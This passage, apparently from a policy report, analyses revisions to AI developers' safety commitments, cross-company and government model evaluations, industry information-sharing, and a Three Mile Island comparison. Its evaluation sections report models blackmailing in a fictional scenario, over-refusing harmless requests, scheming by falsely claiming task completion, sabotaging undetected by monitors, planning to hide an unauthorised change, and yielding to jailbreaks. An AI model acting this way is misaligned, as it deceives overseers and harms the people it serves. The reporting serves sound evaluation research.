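|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent stopgaps, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | A promise to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
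| If a rival is careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Rules for more dangerous models | Defined one level ahead | Defined before a model reaches the threshold | No fixed list of controls; developers should argue convincingly that the risk is low |

Both remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay ends early if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the size of a leading team's lead similarly limits how cautious it can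 be.

Anthropic will also hold back if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument for its own model. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It must say when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models already pose a similar one. If rivals' conduct plays a major role in its case for going ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to account. Anthropic also sets public goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades itself on these goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

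Version 3.0 made outside review compulsory in one case, when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees an almost complete copy, publishes any disagreements and comments on the redactions. In February 2026, none of Anthropic's models met the condition, though the company was already running trials. Under Version 3.0, outsiders therefore get more information about Anthropic's conduct, but Anthropic has more discretion over its decisions.

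### Anthropic's reasons

In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. It argues that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others continued without strong safeguards, because the least careful firms would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument depends on Anthropic's judgements that it does more good by staying at the frontier than it would by holding back, and that its releases do little to speed up its rivals. Anthropic has an interest in reaching both judgements. If either is wrong, a pause might be worthwhile even if no other developer joined.

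Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Anthropic also said that the political mood had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

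To illustrate that last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends security at about SL4, one step lower, even for highly capable models. The example shows that some imaginable safeguards are out of reach, but not that those Anthropic now recommends to the industry are.

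Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, promoted policies of this kind before he joined the company and later argued for the new version. He writes that he hoped companies' voluntary policies would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best available if it was weak. He lists a substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it as "not a core goal".

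Karnofsky also said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, 2026). He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Anthropic had considerable room for judgement in deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later. Crossing the junior-researcher threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written safety case, but not necessarily a pause.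 The next thresholds required ASL-4 protections that Anthropic had not yet defined.

Karnofsky's point is a good argument against letting a company judge when its own expensive promise applies, but a weaker one against the promise itself. An independent evaluator with the power to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for a pause would have removed much of the pressure he describes, though pausing would have cost the company just as much.

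### Whether it was ever a commitment

In his widely read commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. Karnofsky's hopes for such policies are therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic told the public.

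Anthropic told the public fairly clearly that it had committed to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's policy, the company described its protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable feature. When it announced the 2023 policy, Anthropic also acknowledged that the system implicitly required temporary pauses in training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

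Readers of Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong argued over an earlier article on such policies. The article had promised delays "if needed", and one reader thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the article had also warned that commitments might be too hard to enforce universally. People who followed the subject closely could have expected the exception, but most of the public had no reason to.

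Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, commented that he had never believed in the policy and asked people to remember that he was right to call it empty. One reader asked where he had done so in advance. Gallagher writes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht did make such a prediction in July 2024, when they wrote that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

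The critics claim that any promise dropped when keeping it starts to hurt was never a commitment. In their favour, commitments are supposed to hold in that situation, and Anthropic had said in 2023 that it expected the rules to hurt. But by Anthropic's account, the policy led staff to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The 2023 text also openly provided for amendments.

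A narrower criticism fits the facts better: the promise constrained Anthropic while the burden was moderate, and the company withdrew it before the first occasion on which it might have had to stop training for a long time. Nobody outside the company could have known in 2023 how much of a burden it would accept. A rival or government that planned on an unconditional pause would have been relying on something Anthropic was not prepared to deliver.

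### Making one firm's duties depend on another's

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI reserved the right, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some precautions do much less good unless everyone takes them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

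Such conditions are defensible. Suppose two developers' models could give an attacker the same help in building a weapon. If one has no safeguards, the attacker will use that one, and the other firm's safeguards will inconvenience honest customers while preventing little harm. A firm that says in advance that it will cooperate if its rival does also gives the rival a reason to cooperate. In the worked model, firms with this attitude could sustain their promises on trust alone.

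When a third firm joins, it sees two unprotected models on the market and has even less reason to protect its own. The firm that first dropped its safeguards later considers restoring them, but concludes that this would achieve little because attackers could use the other two models. Each decision looks reasonable given the figures behind it, yet all three models end up unprotected, even though all three firms might have preferred them to be protected. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's slows this process but cannot stop it altogether, because a minimum set just above the worst firm's level drops whenever that firm gets worse.

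The versions of Anthropic's policy also differ in what happens when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under the May 2025 footnote, the safeguards stayed in place unless a rival's carelessness gave Anthropic a reason to lower them. Under version 3.0, the promise to match careful rivals takes effect only if there is strong evidence that they are careful, so a lack of information now favours going ahead. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a condition applies.

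The same appendix has a clause that could spread better safeguards between companies. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has found a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard. It does not promise to delay a release to do so.

Anthropic kept all three clauses when it revised the policy over the following months. In version 3.1, of April 2026, it added that it might pause in other situations too. In version 3.4, of July 2026, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This describes an attitude, so nobody could show that the company had broken it. Some changes strengthened oversight. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews, and it must approve the reviewers.

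Other revisions loosened the policy's requirements. The July version requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share that widely as the company grew. It also rewrote the definition of a highly capable model. Under the new definition, a model does not meet the test for faster progress if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress level. The promises to delay and the compulsory outside review both depend on this definition, so a technical revision to it can matter as much as a change to the promises themselves.

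### How much competition explains

None of the reasons Anthropic gave for its October 2024 changes involved a rival. It seems to have lengthened the testing interval to fix an unworkable rule. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the extra time had improved them. Its review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company disclosed these lapses voluntarily, which counts in its favour, and made its own judgment that they posed minimal risk.

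The changes of spring 2025 are harder to interpret. In March, Anthropic dropped the promise about ASL-4. In May, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That argument is reasonable, but both changes came shortly before the first model that would have had to meet the old rules. Anthropic may have been clearing the way for a launch, or it may have discovered faults in its rules when it first tried to apply them. The timing doesn't suggest a response to any particular rival.

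Anthropic says it removed the general pause because of competition. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Release dates are weak evidence for or against this explanation. OpenAI and Google both launched stronger models in the same month, but developers now release models so often that almost any date would have followed a rival's launch. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was not reacting to a pause that had gone wrong.

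But the other reasons Anthropic gave do not explain the change on their own. When test results were ambiguous, it had kept its promises by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. And if the safeguards for the next level were impossible to build, the 2023 policy already required a pause until they became possible. That impossibility would justify abandoning the rule only if pausing would hurt Anthropic too much or do no good, and both depend on what rivals would do in the meantime.

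The lack of a law binding every developer also mattered, because such a law would have made pausing much less of a disadvantage for each of them. Without one, Anthropic risked losing ground to rivals if it paused. Competition was therefore probably a necessary part of the cause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the promise in 2026. Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it refused to treat their models as an excuse. By 2026 its own models were close to the thresholds, so the disadvantages of pausing were no longer distant.

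The law may also have encouraged weaker commitments, since companies have a reason to promise less when they can be punished for breaking promises they write themselves. A California statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to meet this requirement, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and free of binding safeguards. The detailed promises therefore remained outside the law, and Anthropic could change them without penalty. Even a breach of the framework the law covers would carry a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

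### Promises kept at a cost

The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 are the best example in this history of Anthropic keeping its word when doing so was a burden. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed them, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied them as a "precautionary and provisional" step, according to Obsolete. They included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and tighter security against theft. Anthropic expected security at this level to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

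This is at most moderate evidence against the strongest form of the temptation claim, that every developer drops any promise that costs money. Anthropic later described the costs to the company as "reasonable", and some competitors introduced similar biological filters, so Anthropic did not bear the burden alone.

A smaller case followed in February 2026. Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for any future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had decided that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required a safety case. Writing the report took work but did not hold back a product. The releases that developers delayed in autumn 2026 may be a harder test.

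### Who checks whether companies comply

Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report without judging whether its conclusions were sound.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, compares developers' published frameworks with what they do when they release a model. Gallagher describes its findings on four companies case by case, without giving scores. The clearest case is xAI. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, and a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored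 49%, just inside the limit.

The finding against OpenAI depends on how the company's wording is interpreted. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its operators' wishes. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but no independent body had the authority to settle the question before release.

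The evidence against Google is more circumstantial. Its framework calls for new evaluations when performance improves materially. An updated version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had carried out additional ones. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher's inference that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along is plausible but unproven.

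A group that wants stricter rules hand-picked these failures, so they cannot show how often developers keep their promises. They do show that it is easiest to catch a company breaking a promise when the promise is precise. xAI's fixed percentage left it little room to argue, whereas OpenAI could dispute what its own words meant. Grading companies on compliance alone would therefore tend to reward vague promises, and Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably pass Anthropic on its thin legal framework for that reason. Version 3.0 has the same problem. Anyone can check whether a Risk Report appeared on time, but Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

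Findings about rivals can now also change what Anthropic has promised to do. Its commitment to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, is being careful. Evaluators would have to vouch for all of those firms before the commitment took effect, and a credible report of weak safeguards at one of them would be enough to suspend it.

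## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

Anthropic's 2026 policy makes some of its duties depend on evidence about rivals. The company had gathered some evidence of this kind in June and early July 2025, when it tested OpenAI's models and let OpenAI test Claude. The two companies published separate reports on 27 August.

### What each company tested

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran most of the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI tested the two Claude models and compared them with the same four of its own. All six models were already public, and each company used the other's through the API normally available to outside developers. Each company also relaxed some of the external filters on requests and answers, because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore apply to the models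 themselves and not to products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra protection.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the testing. In the largest test, a version of Claude invented situations and played the user in long conversations with each model. Claude also scored the results, usually without being told which model had produced them. The researchers looked for flattery, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and help with crimes. A separate test measured whether a model could sabotage a task without a monitor detecting it.

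In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) tested whether a model follows its standing instructions when a user pushes against them, and whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. It also tested whether a model makes up facts, and whether it schemes, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible task.

### What they found

Both companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are now of historical interest. Anthropic found worrying behaviour in all six models, but no severe misbehaviour. It rated o3 as good as or better than its own models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when their instructions encouraged them to help with harmful requests. The report groups o4-mini with o3 in its summary, but with the weaker models in its detailed findings.

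o3 was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that gave models a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had altered the scenario for those two models, so these figures are not comparable with those for the others. The Claude models were better at hidden sabotage, though Anthropic thought this was mostly because its testing software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

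In OpenAI's tests, the two Claude models and o3 had perfect scores for keeping a password secret. The Claude models were the best at following standing instructions that conflicted with a user's request. When asked factual questions without access to web search, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. They rarely made false statements as a result, but in a test about real people o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. All the models did very well on such questions when they could search.

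The scheming test ran each model 100 times on each of 13 scenarios. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini did poorly, as did Claude Opus 4 when it reasoned before answering. Overall, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by their automatic grader.

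Both reports warn against using the scores to rank the companies. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had designed most of its scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models. Some models also detected that they were being tested, which may have changed their behavior.

### A competent examiner with a stake in the result

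Each company gained new tests from people who build similar systems. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests, such as the one on whistleblowing, explored less familiar situations, and that the results largely confirmed its own research priorities. Anthropic said it had learned about Claude's limitations and improved its testing tools.

Neither company revealed much technical knowledge, since the models were publicly available. But Anthropic was more exposed, because OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, while Anthropic could not run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

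The larger risk was to their reputations, because a competitor could search for embarrassing answers and show them to customers. Anthropic described a made-up scenario in which GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments for a 68-year-old widow. OpenAI published reasoning in which Claude Opus 4 planned how to avoid admitting an unauthorised change. The companies opened their models to each other at the same time, which avoided a problem from the worked model, where a firm that opens up alone can lose out to one that stays closed.

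A rival's staff know how to test these models, and the developer does not control them, so they meet the minimum definition of an independent evaluator. But their employer sells a competing product and may benefit if they exaggerate a flaw. The rival also has a reason to be lenient, because the developer has yet to report on the rival's models. And since both companies benefit from public confidence in AI, neither gains much by publicising a weakness they share.

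The reports show little sign of such bias. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI blamed its own grader for a result that made Claude look worse. Still, the companies chose their own tests and examples, and they exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say the exchange was meant to prevent serious misunderstandings, but outsiders cannot tell whether it also softened the reports.

The exercise produced public evidence, since anyone could read the two reports, with their methods, examples and caveats. But the evidence was soon out of date, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the reports appeared, and neither report included test results for it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* used the findings to suggest what businesses should add to their own tests of GPT-5, which was probably the best use of the findings.

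The exercise revealed much less about safety commitments, because neither company checked whether the other had followed its own policy.

OpenAI hoped the exercise would show how to evaluate safety across the industry. Anthropic expected joint tests to be only "a small part" of its evaluation work because they take so much organising, and it thought publishing test materials could reach more people.

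Anthropic later reported on a study that covered more developers. Members of its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, used more than 300,000 scenarios to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A single team did this research, and the four companies did not test one another's models as part of it.

### What the government institutes published

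Government evaluators do not sell a competing model. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after its release. They had run the tests before the release and given Anthropic their findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), from the standards agency that houses the American institute, gives these scores:

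| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that people achieved (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

The American hacking test had only 40 challenges, so the gap in the first row is a single challenge. In biology, the model did much worse than human experts on most questions but sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software.

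The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks against the model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The British testers also routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, which was not unusual, since other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The institutes could inform Anthropic's decision but had no power over it.

Their longer technical report describes the tests in enough detail that other researchers could check the methods and repeat the parts that used public questions. It also warns that the results do not show whether the model was safe to release, because the institutes had limited time with it and tested a narrow range of risks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* cited the failures as a reason to value the American institute's work. The institutes carried out a second joint test,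 described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The British institute withheld its biology findings on Claude but published its other results. An evaluator can therefore withhold the most dangerous information and still give the public some results to judge.

### Repairs that outsiders heard about from the company

In 2025, the institutes also helped OpenAI find and fix weaknesses. The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed both flaws within one business day.

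The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that May. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitoring systems. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its filters, and the two teams repeated the process. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

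This work probably helped OpenAI's customers more than the cross-test did, because the company fixed weaknesses in products people were using. But the public learned of it mainly from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short note that credits CAISI with security improvements and refers readers to the companies' blogs for details. It confirms that the work took place but doesn't independently describe which weaknesses remained.

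There are good reasons to keep a security flaw secret until the developer has fixed it. But if the developer alone decides what to disclose afterwards, it can advertise the repairs that make it look responsive and leave out the reports it disputed or ignored. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but readers of its post can't rule it out.

### More testing and less publication in 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) described these five companies as all the major American developers, although the list leaves out Meta.

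Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). The sources said CAISI was still testing models internally.

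OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's power. This is modest evidence that developers value a trusted government tester. The companies may also have preferred a familiar evaluator over national-security officials who might delay a release.

The rules for testing aren't public either. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had not released the text by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom-of-information law (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't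 tell what a company has agreed to when it says it takes part.

By November, CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still belonged to the Commerce Department, but officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

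Officials can still use unpublished results, but customers can't use them to choose a careful developer, and developers can't use them to check on each other. Closer White House control also makes the tests less reassuring, because a favourable result might reflect a company's political standing.

UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. Companies can benefit from that help even if the public never sees the results, but outsiders also need regular publication, including of findings that a company would rather not advertise. The same question of who controls the report arises for evaluators with access to a developer's internal systems, such as those who began work in autumn 2026.

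### A private channel between developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It develops good practice, supports research and helps developers exchange information about serious risks. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from attackers, and dangerous abilities that might cause large-scale harm.

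A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a warning can let a competitor learn of the problem before it is attacked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods, and that this has helped them make their systems safer. The exchange is confidential and must comply with competition law. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

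Outsiders see much less than the Forum's members do. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, testified in June 2026 that it publishes some information about risks and safety practices on its website and keeps a separate private channel for members. The progress update gives no count of the warnings members have exchanged and describes no particular flaw that a member fixed as a result. The claim that the exchange works is plausible, but it comes from an industry-funded organisation.

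Developers may also brief governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes this as a voluntary and often informal exchange in which both sides agree on what is useful to share. A developer could warn officials about a new danger before finishing its tests, which a formal reporting duty might discourage. But it could also say nothing about a danger that would delay its next release.

The Forum's exchange helps members defend their models, but it is not designed to show which members keep their promises. A company could warn its rivals about every jailbreak it finds while quietly dropping a test from its own policy. A member could also free-ride by using the others' warnings and withholding its own discoveries, and only the other members would have much chance of noticing.

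## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: operators who inspect one another

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings in private, but they do not inspect one another. American nuclear plant operators have done both for more than four decades. They set up a joint inspection body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of every operator. Trout writes of the damage "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to AI developers' collective reputation.

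### What failed in March 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. The plant had been running for only 12 weeks (Lanouette, *Atomic Energy, 1945–1985*). The radiation that escaped caused no detectable harm to the public.

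President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission, concluded that faulty equipment started the accident but that badly trained operators turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. Physics Today reported at the time that the commission saw "people-related problems" as the major cause, including how managers and regulators had prepared the operators.

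The commission also found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and that the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged his employer to give operators clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. The accident was therefore a preventable failure even on a strict definition, because people in the industry already knew of the precaution and it would have cost almost nothing.

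### Building times and costs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, issued no new operating licences for about a year after the accident. Between 1979 and 1985, it introduced stricter inspections, new training standards and revised licensing procedures, as *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* recounts. These rules applied to every utility, not only the owner of the damaged plant.

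Building a reactor became extremely slow. Lanouette gives two examples from the mid-1980s: Shoreham in New York, which took 12 years and cost $4.2 billion, and Diablo Canyon in California, which took 17 years and cost $5.6 billion. But work on both began long before the accident, at Diablo Canyon in about 1968. Diablo Canyon's delays had much to do with an offshore fault and with engineers who used the wrong drawings for the plant's earthquake supports.

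The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a better example of a costly response to Three Mile Island. After the accident, the NRC required a workable emergency plan for the area around each plant. Local officials refused to take part in one for Shoreham because they did not believe residents could get out in time, and the finished plant closed without entering commercial operation. Whether that was an overreaction depends on whether residents could have evacuated in time.

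Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined costs more systematically in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. Using data on 107 American plants, they estimated that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas costs in most industries fall with experience. They also found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the rise in the cost of one standard design between 1976 and 1987.

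Safety rules probably caused a good part of that 72%, but nobody knows how much. The government database behind the figures listed many possible causes, including the spread of rules and standards, work that crews had to redo because designs kept changing, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Some of these are effects of regulation and some are ordinary bad management.

The best evidence that the accident itself had an effect is a steep drop between 1979 and 1980 in the amount of steel and concrete that crews installed per hour of work. Over the whole period, this measure of productivity fell five to six times faster than in American construction generally. New requirements to document and check work are a likely reason. But in interviews, workers at six plants reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and they blamed more than a quarter of the lost time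 on missing tools and materials, which had little to do with inspectors.

The study's estimate that safety accounted for about 30% of the cost increase applies only to the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, which made up 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The estimate covers 1976 to 2017, and about four-fifths of the increase came after 1987. It counts safety only where inspectors and other safety staff on site slowed the work. Eash-Gates and colleagues say that safety probably influenced other causes too, such as the decision to redesign the building. The 30% therefore doesn't measure how much of the total cost increase safety rules caused, or what Three Mile Island cost the industry.

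In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke puts more weight on government, arguing that rising costs reflected policy choices because several other countries avoided such increases. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety rules. Earlier research cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that France cut costs when one firm built the same model repeatedly, whereas American utilities ordered various designs from several suppliers. The low cost figures reported for parts of Asia also come largely from the companies involved, without independent checks.

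### A decline that had already begun

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* attributes the industry's troubles in the early 1970s to lower forecasts of electricity demand, difficulty raising money, problems with state approvals and competition from coal. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

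The accident may still have harmed the industry, since 60% of the cancellations came afterwards. By 1983, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of all the capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. Koomey (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that no reactor in his data received a construction permit after 1979. But a utility that had stopped needing a plant in 1977 might easily have waited until 1980 to cancel it. The accident sped up the industry's decline, though the records are not enough to separate its effect from those of high interest rates and slow growth in demand.

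### Whether the rules were worth their cost

One sign of regulatory overreaction is that the rules fall on blameless firms, but it is hard to judge whether the other utilities were blameless. The Kemeny Commission called for fundamental changes at the NRC and, to the extent that the companies it had examined were typical, across the industry. If the commission was right, many of the other utilities had the same weaknesses as Three Mile Island's operator and had been luckier.

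The case for the rules starts with the cost of the accident. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, and the owner lost a nearly new plant. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before the accident, and have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. If the risk had stayed at one meltdown in 500 reactor-years, we would expect about eight more. A single accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier risk, which may have been much lower. But even at one in 2,000, the chance of no meltdowns since the accident would be only about one in seven. Plants therefore very probably became safer, although this rough calculation can't show that the new rules were the reason.

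The case against the rules adopted after the accident is that nobody was injured. Devanney objects in *TMI Lessons* that the NRC's inquiry treated such accidents as self-evidently intolerable without asking what it would cost to prevent them. The objection is fair, because judging whether a rule is worthwhile requires weighing its costs against its benefits. The rules also varied a great deal. Better training and clearer instructions directly addressed the causes of the accident and cost little compared with a reactor, while changing the requirements for half-built plants meant paying crews to take apart what they had just built.

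Three Mile Island therefore supports part of the backlash claim, because one firm's preventable failure brought expensive rules for every firm in the industry. But there is no good estimate of whether the rules' total costs exceeded their benefits, and the slump that people often blame on them began years before the accident.

### How the operators' institute works

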